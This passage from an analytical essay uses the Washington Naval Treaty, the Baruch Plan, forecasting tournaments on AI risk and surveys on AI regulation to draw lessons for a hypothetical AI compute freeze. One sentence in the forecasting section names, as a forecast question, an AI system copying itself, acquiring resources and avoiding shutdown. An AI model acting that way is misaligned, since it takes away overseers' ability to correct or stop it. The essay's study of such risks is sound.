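The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the follower is drawing inferences, it should respond to better evidence, such as a sacrifice by the leader or the right to choose among several versions of the limit. If it is reacting to the proposer's name, a different messenger might be enough. In the 1980s survey, the proposal won nearly as much support when it was attributed to analysts as when it was attributed to Reagan.

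Sacrifices meant to show good faith, known as costly signals, may not persuade the people who most need convincing. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals mainly reassured the respondents who needed reassurance least, and opinion became more divided. The theory of costly signals assumes that the receiver can see how much the sender gave up, but a committed hawk can interpret the same act as a trick, or as a concession the sender would have made anyway.

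In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon list reactive devaluation among several biases that favour confrontation. Another is loss aversion. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which makes them reluctant to accept objectively fair exchanges. Two governments that each give up something worth 5 and receive something worth 7 would both gain, but if each counts its own loss double, the 5 feels like 10 and both refuse. A third bias is the illusion of transparency, in which actors who mean well assume their good intentions are obvious and so do too little to reassure the other side. Jervis saw this mistake in Acheson's remark about NATO.

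*Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* found that people could overcome the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss once they understood that a lopsided agreement would be hard to put into practice. By the same reasoning, a leader might do better to argue that an unfair limit would collapse than that its own motives are pure.

### Months of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether people who disagree about the danger of AI can persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats.

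Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams with the same kind of participant, and later in mixed teams. Before giving their final estimates, they read another team's reasoning. The institute offered money for good forecasts and for persuasive explanations. Because it could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, it scored some long-range answers by how well participants predicted what other forecasters would say.

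| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters, final median | AI experts, final median |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The participants exchanged millions of words, but the two groups barely converged. They disagreed more about AI than about any other threat in the tournament. The rewards may have made persuasion slightly less effective, because a superforecaster who expects her peers to keep their estimates low has a financial reason to keep hers low too.

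The institute tried again in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI: 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. Over about two months, the participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

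| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned experts | about 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | about 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group moved further in percentage points, towards the sceptics. A government that opens an honest debate about AI risk to persuade a rival should be prepared for its own officials to become less worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement and found little sign that participants had failed to engage or had misunderstood each other. Different expectations for the next few years explained only a small part of the gap. The groups differed much more about what would happen after 2030, including how quickly AI would transform society and how well people would adapt. They also seemed to differ in general outlook, with sceptics wanting much stronger evidence before accepting a prediction so far outside experience.

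The two groups also disagreed less when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. For the chance of extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. A diplomat might find more common ground with a doubtful government by asking about serious damage from AI than about extinction this century.

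One of the most useful test questions the groups found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to a question like this to close only about 1 point of the 20-percentage-point gap between them. That figure is an average over the answers yes and no, so a yes could move them by more.

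In the earlier worked example, the follower had to raise its estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent before it would accept the original offer. The sceptics in the collaboration changed their estimates by about 0.02 percentage points. They were hard to persuade, since the institute had recruited them for their doubts and many had spent months on the subject in the tournament. A minister hearing the case for the first time might be easier to persuade. But a follower that admits the danger weakens its case for refusing a limit, whereas the sceptics had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

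The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared the tournament's forecasts with the answers to some of its short-range questions, which were known by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

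Across all the short-range questions, neither group was clearly more accurate, and individual accuracy had no clear relation to people's estimates of existential risk. The results therefore don't show that the worried experts were right about the danger as well. A follower can admit that it misjudged the speed of AI and still doubt that AI will escape control. Faster progress might even make the follower more eager to race, because the prize would look closer.

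### Public opinion on AI rules and weapons

People can believe AI is risky and still support building more of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky supported these uses more, although the researchers had predicted they would support them less. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents treat military AI as a strategic necessity because they think it is too dangerous for their country to leave to others.

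The survey measured a correlation and included no questions about agreements, so it can't show that frightening people about AI would make them want more of it in their armies, or how they would view a deal to limit it. It does show that saying "AI is dangerous" is not enough on its own to build support for restraint. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, which suggests that a narrow limit on letting machines make the decision to kill would start with more public support than a general limit on military AI.

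Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing proposals with a conjoint experiment in December 2025. This method shows people pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features and asks which they prefer, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The 14,239 respondents lived in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals prioritized safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked at the national or international level.

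Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable cared more about safety than others did, so here a belief in the danger went with support for stricter rules. The results also differed by country:

| | Safety or innovation | International or national rules |
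|---|---|---|
| Five other countries | Safety | International |
| United States | Safety | No clear preference |
| China | Leaned to safety, but possibly by chance | National |

The two countries where the public did not favour international rules were thus the two whose agreement would matter most for a limit on frontier AI. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where people's preferences also reflect their country's competitive position. A more hopeful result for arms control was that people across the seven countries combined preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for the workplace or policing.

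However, "international" is vague in this experiment. An American who rejects international regulation may be thinking of a United Nations agency, a treaty that China would break, or the cost to American firms. Neither this experiment nor *Beyond Killer Robots* varied who proposed the rules, whether a rival would follow them, or who would bear the costs. Nobody appears to have repeated the Reagan and Gorbachev survey with a proposal to limit AI, so the size of reactive devaluation between Americans and Chinese on such proposals is unknown.

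Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show Americans and Chinese the same two-year freeze and vary whether Washington, Beijing or a panel of scientists proposed it. They could also vary whether the rival had already agreed, and whether the freeze held each side at its current level or set one ceiling for both. If the proposer's name mattered much less once respondents knew what each side would lose, they had probably been guessing the terms from the name. If it mattered as much as before, a more generous offer from the same government might do little to win public support.

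### From individuals to governments

Governments decide in groups, and *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested in three large experiments whether discussion removes some of these biases. Groups were as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and to two other biases, reading intent into an adversary's actions and taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. This was true both of groups with a hierarchy and of groups that decided as equals. Diverse groups did no better than uniform ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), that the work challenges "the idea of groups as a panacea for improving decision-making."

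Ministers have more experience than most participants in experiments, but this may affect their responses less than one would expect. In *Re-assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2021), Kertzer reviewed experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups generally responded similarly. Their starting opinions can still differ. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Few of them would have been policymakers, so this only hints at how officials think.

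A government's decision-making process can change how it bargains, even if the process doesn't affect these biases. In *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making*, groups of different sizes played a crisis game under different voting rules. The results broadly fitted a theory in which the voting rule can make a group bluff more or less, depending on the stakes. A follower with one dominant ruler and a follower that needs a legislature's consent might therefore reply differently in public to the same offer, even if they privately valued it the same.

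Unlike a pedestrian, a government can also have its engineers estimate how a compute ceiling would affect each side, so it has less need to judge the offer by who made it. But the estimates reach the head of government through advisers, and some political scientists argue that advisers' recommendations depend largely on which institution employs them. A defence ministry could see the freeze as an attempt to hold the country back while the science ministry sees it as a sensible precaution, and the country's answer would then depend on which ministry the head of government trusted.

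## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In 1921 three naval powers faced roughly the same choice as in the invented freeze, but over battleships instead of compute. The United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers, according to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). Japan had just launched the *Mutsu*, the largest battleship in the world, and Britain was building four very large warships to keep up. On 12 November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries scrap the big ships they were building, start no more for ten years, and hold their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The offer stunned the admirals, and the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes it as an "anchor" for the bargaining that followed.

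Five powers signed the resulting treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets these long-term totals:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
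|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France and Italy, each | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The first three capital-ship totals are in the famous 5:5:3 ratio. At the start, the United States kept 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty limited the size of cruisers, destroyers and submarines but not their numbers, and the powers spent the next decade quarrelling over these ships.

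The treaty had no inspectors. Each government promised to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, laid the keel and finished the work, and to give the ship's dimensions. That was probably enough, since a battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide. As with most of the Cold War limits that Coe and Vaynman studied, each side could monitor the other without the other's cooperation. Fear of cheating therefore played little part in Japan's decision, and the argument was nearly all about relative gains.

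### What Japan received for a smaller fleet

Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the American ratio. In return, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, he demanded a freeze on Pacific fortifications to make up for Japan's weaker fleet. Under Article XIX, the United States could build no new bases or coastal defences in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong and its islands east of 110 degrees longitude, which left it free to fortify Singapore. Japan accepted the freeze for its outlying islands, including Formosa and the Kuriles, but not for its home islands. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific to fight Japan would therefore be far from any dockyard fit to repair it.

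Katō also saved the *Mutsu*, which the American plan would have scrapped. In exchange, Japan scrapped more of its older ships, the Americans completed two battleships that were over 90 per cent finished, and the British were allowed to build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018).

Japan gained from American restraint as well. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that Katō saw that mutual cuts would shrink the fleet that threatened Japan.

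### A quarrel over one and a half battleships

The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907. The historian Sadao Asada, who used Japanese naval records for his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, traces the figure to a simple rule. Japanese planners held that a fleet crossing the ocean to attack needed at least 1.5 times the strength of the fleet defending. If Japan's fleet is a fraction $r$ of America's, the American margin is $1/r$, and Japan is safe by this rule when

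$$\frac{1}{r}<1.5,\qquad\text{that is, when } r>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

| Japanese share | American margin | Enough to attack, by the planners' rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.67 | Yes |
| 65% | 1.54 | Yes, just |
| 70% | 1.43 | No |

Seventy per cent of the American limit would have been 367,500 tons. This was 52,500 tons more than Japan got, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. An officer who believed the 70 per cent rule would have thought Japan could not defend itself against the United States without that extra tonnage.

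The Americans seem to have used nearly the same number. In 1920 the Japanese obtained a confidential American war plan. From this and similar intelligence, their naval staff gathered that the US Navy thought it needed at least a three-to-two superiority. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval expert, later wrote that this was why the Americans insisted on 60 percent and the Japanese on 70.

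If both navies believed the rule, no ratio could satisfy both. Japan's planners described 70 per cent as enough for defence but too little for attack, yet their war plan began with capturing the American base on Luzon, in the Philippines. A Japanese fleet strong enough to keep the Americans away from Japan could also stop them rescuing the Philippines.

The fortification freeze got around this by weakening an attacking fleet without changing the number of ships. Suppose the lack of bases cost the Americans a tenth of their strength by the time they arrived. At the 60 per cent ratio, their margin would fall from 1.67 to 1.5, which was the threshold, and any greater loss would put Japan on the safe side of it. Nobody measured the real loss, but the calculation shows why a sensible admiral could care more about whether Guam was fortified than about the ratio.

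The rule also depended on the doubtful assumption that the Americans would sail early with the ships they had. Some Japanese officers asked in the 1920s what would happen if the Americans waited and built an overwhelming fleet first. A 70 per cent ratio at the outbreak of war would then have been worth very little.

### The two Katōs

Both Katōs started from the fact that American industry was far stronger than Japan's. Katō Tomosaburō had designed Japan's great naval building programme, but in 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that Japan could not compete with the United States. He thought modern war depended on a country's whole economy, and that a naval race would ruin Japan's. He held that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was "the essence of national defence".

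Katō Kanji, by contrast, argued that America needed only a modest fleet in peacetime because its factories could turn to building warships once fighting began. Japan lacked that capacity, so it needed its ships ready on the first day. He also thought a sovereign country had a right to full equality, so accepting 70 per cent was already a concession. In his view, the United States was dictating an "unequal treaty" that would replace Japan's supremacy in the Far East with American supremacy.

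So two officers of the same navy, in the same delegation, read the same terms differently, one as a safeguard and the other as dominance, because they compared them with different alternatives. The minister had in mind a race that might leave Japan with half the American fleet or less. Katō Kanji compared 60 per cent with what he thought Japan deserved. The minister's case was weaker if Congress was never going to pay for the whole American programme, which is quite possible, because Japan would then have made a concession to stop ships that would not have been finished anyway.

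Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) reports that some Japanese called the invitation to the Washington conference "the greatest calamity" ever to befall their empire, while others realised that declining it might leave Japan isolated and still burdened with ruinous naval spending.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, used his rank to override opposition to the ratio. He ignored a navy committee that had told him in July 1921 that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent. Katō Kanji had a telegraph officer wire his dissent to Tokyo without the minister's knowledge, but found that the minister had already secured the government's approval through a private channel. The minister told Tokyo that Anglo-American coercion was "a fantasy". On the day Japan accepted the ratio, a witness saw Katō Kanji in tears, shouting that war with America had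 begun.

### The telegrams the Americans read

The United States secretly read Japanese diplomatic messages during the conference. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau, which the State Department and the army jointly funded, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference began. The U.S. Army reports that his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages between the participating governments and their delegates over a few months, and that knowing the lowest ratio Japan would accept put the United States in a powerful position.

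The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, is more reserved and describes the messages as "of mixed importance". Some revealed Tokyo's internal arguments in good time, but others came late and covered what newspapers had already printed.

Soon after Hughes's speech, newspapers carried a statement attributed to Katō Tomosaburō asking for "slightly greater than 60 percent". Anyone who read it could guess that Japan would accept less than 70 percent. Hughes quoted the statement in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* and told the ambassador to do his utmost to stop Japan from insisting on a change.

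The decrypts probably made Hughes more willing to hold out for 60 per cent when he might otherwise have settled for 65. But according to Asada in Goldstein and Maurer, Katō Tomosaburō decided almost at once that Japan had to accept the American figure, so Hughes might have got 60 without the decrypts. Even if codebreaking did lower Japan's ratio by 5 points, 65 per cent would still have failed the planners' test.

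Yardley made the operation public in 1931 in his book *The American Black Chamber*, as American Heritage recounts. A Japanese officer who already believed that the Americans had imposed the ratio could now add that they had secretly known Japan's negotiating position.

### How the minority view became policy

Katō Tomosaburō knew that his victory was fragile. After becoming prime minister in June 1922, he wanted to let civilians serve as navy minister and to put the Naval General Staff, which drew up war plans, firmly under the minister, but he achieved neither reform. Katō Kanji was by then the staff's vice-chief, and in February 1923 the government adopted a defence policy that named the United States as the main enemy of both army and navy. The policy predicted a clash "sooner or later" over China and American discrimination against Japanese immigrants. Katō Tomosaburō, who was seriously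 ill, reluctantly consented. He died that August, the month the treaty took effect.

The cuts had also made enemies among junior officers. The naval academy's 1922 intake was less than a fifth of the previous year's, and three of the young officers who took part in a political assassination in 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cuts. As commander of the fleet, Katō Kanji tried to make up for the shortage of ships with relentless night exercises. During one in August 1927, a double collision between four warships caused 120 casualties. Afterward, he told his commanders that they must train even harder.

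American conduct made the treaty harder for its supporters to defend. In 1925 the US fleet sent 56 vessels on a cruise to Australia and New Zealand, which Katō Kanji's circle saw as a rehearsal for an attack. At a failed conference in Geneva in 1927, an American admiral told the Japanese that if they would not accept 60 per cent in smaller warships too, the United States would impose it through a naval arms race backed by "unlimited wealth". Japan's delegates tried to settle for 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers, but their navy vice-minister ordered them to withdraw the offer.

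Support for the treaty had not collapsed, however. In 1928 a committee of senior officers judged it "on the whole advantageous" to Japan because it limited two industrial giants. The same committee said that a 70 per cent ratio in the smaller ships was necessary to the nation's existence, so support for that figure evidently extended beyond the treaty's opponents.

The London conference of 1930 took up those ships. By then Katō Kanji was head of the Naval General Staff. American and Japanese civilians worked out a compromise that came close to Japan's demands on paper:

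| | Japan's demand | The compromise |
|---|---|---|
| All smaller warships together | 70% | 69.75% |
| Heavy cruisers | 70% | 60%, but slightly over 70% in practice until 1936 |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, equal to the United States |

Wakatsuki Reijirō, the civilian who led the delegation, thought Japan had won the substance of all its demands and called equality in submarines an enormous American concession. His naval advisers were appalled. They planned to use submarines to wear down the American battle fleet as it crossed the Pacific, not to fight other submarines, so they cared about how many Japan had, regardless of how many the Americans had. Katō Kanji complained that the offer was the crust of a pie without the filling.

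Prime Minister Hamaguchi overruled him, with the emperor's encouragement, and Japan signed. In July 1930 the Supreme Military Council told the emperor that the navy opposed keeping the London treaty beyond 1936. In November an assassin shot Hamaguchi, who later died of the wound. Ōsumi Mineo, the vice-minister who had blocked the Geneva compromise, became navy minister in 1933 and forced out the ablest officers who favoured limits.

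According to *Return to great power competition*, the Japanese navy lost control of the public debate after the 1930 London conference and the Manchurian crisis of 1931, and from the middle of 1933 it campaigned to regain control. The Washington treaty ran to the end of 1936 and required two years' notice to terminate, which Japan gave in December 1934.

### Why Japan left

The ratio alone does not explain Japan's withdrawal. At London, Japan's overall ratio came within a quarter of a point of 70 per cent, but Katō Kanji had already decided that 70 was not enough, and his opposition grew fiercer. The 1928 committee, which shared his belief in 70 per cent for smaller ships, still wanted to keep the treaty. A better offer in 1922 might have taken away the most effective grievance of the treaty's opponents, but it would not have satisfied officers who wanted equality.

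Domestic politics explains much more. Japan accepted the limit because Admiral Katō Tomosaburō had the authority to silence the other admirals, and nobody after him did. Saitō Makoto, who had led the Geneva delegation and was prime minister in 1933, blamed the navy's turmoil on Katō Kanji's hostility to Katō Tomosaburō's policy. Asada largely agrees in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer. However, he relies on naval records, and a historian using those is likely to find the causes within the navy.

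Japan's willingness to accept the 60 per cent ratio also depended on its aims. The ratio was tolerable while Japan meant to defend its home waters and stay on good terms with Washington. It became much less tolerable after the army seized Manchuria in 1931, which made a clash over China more likely. Japan already wanted a free hand in China in 1923, when its defence policy treated American activity there as grounds for war, but after 1931 it was acting on that wish.

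The Japanese navy had resolved to drop the London treaty's limits more than a year before the conquest of Manchuria, so the conquest cannot have started the navy's revolt against them. It more likely removed the remaining reasons for a government to resist the navy, as Prime Minister Hamaguchi had done before he was killed for it.

Goldstein and Maurer argue in their introduction that the treaty also hurt the United States and Britain, because its limits left both countries too slow to rearm in the 1930s. But Japan's exit freed the United States from its ceiling on total battleship tonnage, which exposed Japan to the naval race that Katō Tomosaburō had told parliament Japan could not win.

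## The Baruch Plan of 1946

The naval powers could count each other's battleships from a distance. Uranium mines and laboratories were much easier to hide, so a limit on atomic weapons needed some way to inspect them inside other countries. The gap between the leader and the follower was also wider than in 1922, because only the United States had atomic bombs.

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as chief negotiator, addressed the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He told the delegates that they were there to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He then offered to give up the American bombs, and much of the argument that followed was about when the United States would do so.

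### An international owner for the dangerous work

Baruch started from a report that the State Department had received in March. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, ran the committee that produced it. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of the text.

Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to do all the dangerous work itself. It would control uranium from the mine onwards, run the plants that made bomb material and carry out any research on explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safe power reactors under licence. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* records that the consultants thought it unrealistic to rely on a simple agreement to outlaw atomic weapons. They also rejected a system of national programmes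 checked by international inspectors.

International ownership makes an inspector's job simpler. If only the authority may mine uranium, an inspector who finds a national mine has found a violation, and doesn't need to work out what the ore is for.

The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. A country that seized the plants on its soil would also give the others clear warning.

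One part of the scheme depended on "denaturing" reactor fuel. The consultants thought they could mix in another isotope so that nobody could readily make a bomb from the fuel. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that other scientists criticised the idea almost at once and that denaturing never worked well enough.

The consultants wrote nothing about punishing violators. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, they left this out on purpose to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

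The Acheson-Lilienthal Report held that the transition to international control had to begin with raw materials, because nothing else would work without control of them. It left most of the remaining timetable to negotiation, including when the United States would hand over its plants and bombs. The transition chapter, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, acknowledged that the order of these steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the controls. It also assured American readers that if the plan broke down along the way, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." That was sensible to tell a nervous Congress, but the report soon became public, so Soviet officials could read it too.

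### What Baruch changed

Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Zaidi and Dafoe list wounded pride among his likely reasons for rewriting it, along with wanting to protect private industry and to reduce the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. He gave much of the mining and refining back to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators.

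In *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, reported the plan's central terms to his government. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the members had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up "condign punishments" for violations.

Baruch also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could leave after seeing the results, before giving up anything important. They treat the survey as one of Baruch's changes, but the consultants had already put raw materials first. Sending the consultants' report to the United Nations unaltered would have removed some irritants without solving this problem.

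Baruch's best-known change concerned the veto that the five permanent members hold in the UN Security Council. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he argued that no country should be able to use the veto to escape punishment for an atomic violation, and that a simple majority should decide.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the dispute over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and other countries could go to war whatever the voting rules were. That seems right as strategy, but it doesn't account for how the Soviets saw the voting. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American." Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have had to open its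 industry to a body in which it expected to lose every vote.

Baruch had also told the American public so often that the veto mattered that he had little room to give way on it.

### Who would take the risk first

American officials had real reasons for wanting control before disarmament. They knew very little about what was happening inside the Soviet Union. They had brought most of their soldiers home and counted on the bomb to make up for the larger Soviet army in Europe. If they destroyed their bombs first and a secret Soviet programme then succeeded, they would have no quick way to recover, so they could see the stages as protection against cheating.

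The same stages looked very different to a country without a bomb. International control of uranium would stop a programme that still needed ore but barely affect a country that already had weapons and a stockpile. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should be allowed to keep making bombs through most of the process.

Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made nearly the same complaint. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

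The survey could also have helped an attacker. American war planners had great trouble choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they had so little intelligence about it. Zaidi and Dafoe describe generals, journalists and philosophers who favoured threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. Truman's government did not adopt the idea, but Soviet officials had some reason to worry that inspectors would also gather information for an attack. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that could have satisfied both sides.

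Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered Baruch by proposing a treaty to ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months after the treaty took effect. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that members kept the agreement, both under a Security Council where the veto still applied. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, which in effect left a government that cheated to judge itself.

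| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First | Survey and control of raw materials | Ban on weapons and destruction of all bombs |
| Later | The United States gives up its bombs | A UN committee checks compliance |
| If the plan collapsed in between | The United States has its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium | The United States has no bombs and still can't see into the Soviet Union |
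| Who carries the risk | The Soviet Union | The United States |

In the acceptance rule from the arms-race models, the order of steps changes $K$, the harm a country suffers if its rival breaks the limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side sees a 30 per cent chance that the other will walk out halfway, and that the side that moved first would then lose 40. In Baruch's order, the Soviet Union has an expected loss of 12 and the United States has none. Gromyko's order reverses this. If the two sides split the exchange into four equal rounds, neither would ever risk more than 10, and each side's expected loss would be at most 3.

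Jervis recommended small alternating steps, which look better here than either side's offer. But the exchange was hard to divide into such steps. The United States could have destroyed its bombs a few at a time, whereas a survey of a quarter of the Soviet Union would have revealed very little about whether the rest contained a secret plant.

American officials had considered a looser timetable. In December 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes took a plan to Moscow under which a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete. He omitted key passages about the stages from the text he presented. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to restore them.

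The two orders also posed somewhat different risks to each side. If the United States destroyed its bombs but kept its factories and engineers, it could build more, whereas the Soviet Union could not take back the locations of its plants once the Americans had learned them. But if the United States stopped production while a secret Soviet programme continued, it might have lost its monopoly years early. The American government also expected negotiations to put it at some disadvantage even under Baruch's terms, since they could reveal how few bombs it had and how hard it was trying to buy up the world's uranium.

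### Building while negotiating

On 1 July 1946, less than two weeks after Gromyko's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, and it set off another there later that month. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the tests as one result of the American armed services' competition for a bigger role in atomic warfare. The tests may therefore have had more to do with budgets in Washington than with the Soviet Union. They still gave Soviet officials an easy reason to doubt the American offer to abolish atomic weapons, since the United States was testing them at the same time.

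Stalin had started a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Soviet scientists set out to copy the American method, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. They also used a semi-technical account of the project that the United States government had published a few days after Hiroshima. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of the translation.

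General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had approved that publication, although he was one of the strongest believers in secrecy. His control of secret information strongly influenced what American leaders thought they would lose by accepting a limit. From late 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Few people could challenge this estimate because he based it partly on a secret effort to corner the supply of uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had suggested in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

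The difference mattered for the Baruch Plan because a president who expected the monopoly to last twenty years would have thought he was giving up far more by sharing control than one who expected it to last four. In early 1946 Truman expected the longer monopoly, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute directly to Groves.

Secrecy also hid how small the American arsenal was. In January 1946 American planners drew up a list of 17 Soviet cities to bomb and assumed they would have 196 bombs, counting reserves. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. So for most of the negotiations, neither government knew the size of the arsenal they were arguing about.

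### From the autumn cables to the vote

Skobel'tsyn thought the Soviet side was losing the argument. In October he wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme, that the Soviet delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose any kind of verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations as a way to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that if one side used atomic bombs, the other might answer with atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else".

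On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin to suggest adding permanent inspection bodies, within the framework of the Security Council, to the Soviet proposals. He wrote that the Americans were attacking the proposals for lacking any provision for international control. Stalin agreed two days later. From the public record alone, the change would look like a real move towards the American position, but the private cable suggests it was meant to answer American criticism.

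Holloway concludes from these Wilson Center documents that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped. The cables show that Stalin was willing to adopt the language of inspection as a debating move, but they don't rule out that he would have accepted some inspection if the Americans had disarmed first.

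At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The vote was a clear diplomatic victory for Baruch, but it also showed the Soviet government that it would be outvoted in a body that decided by majority.

The argument over whether a ban or controls should come first continued after the plan failed. In November 1948, Soviet officials drafted instructions for their delegation on a proposal to give each country a quota of atomic production. They held that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb nine months later.

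### Whether better terms would have brought acceptance

Zaidi and Dafoe find that the Americans differed widely in how sincere they were. They see every sign that the consultants who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report believed it could work. Baruch was weakly committed at best, and his team was comfortable with no deal because it expected the United States to keep a dominant position in atomic weapons for decades. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, and any information it could get about the American programme. Those who read the plan as a bid for dominance were therefore partly right about the people offering it, though it had begun as an honest attempt at a safeguard.

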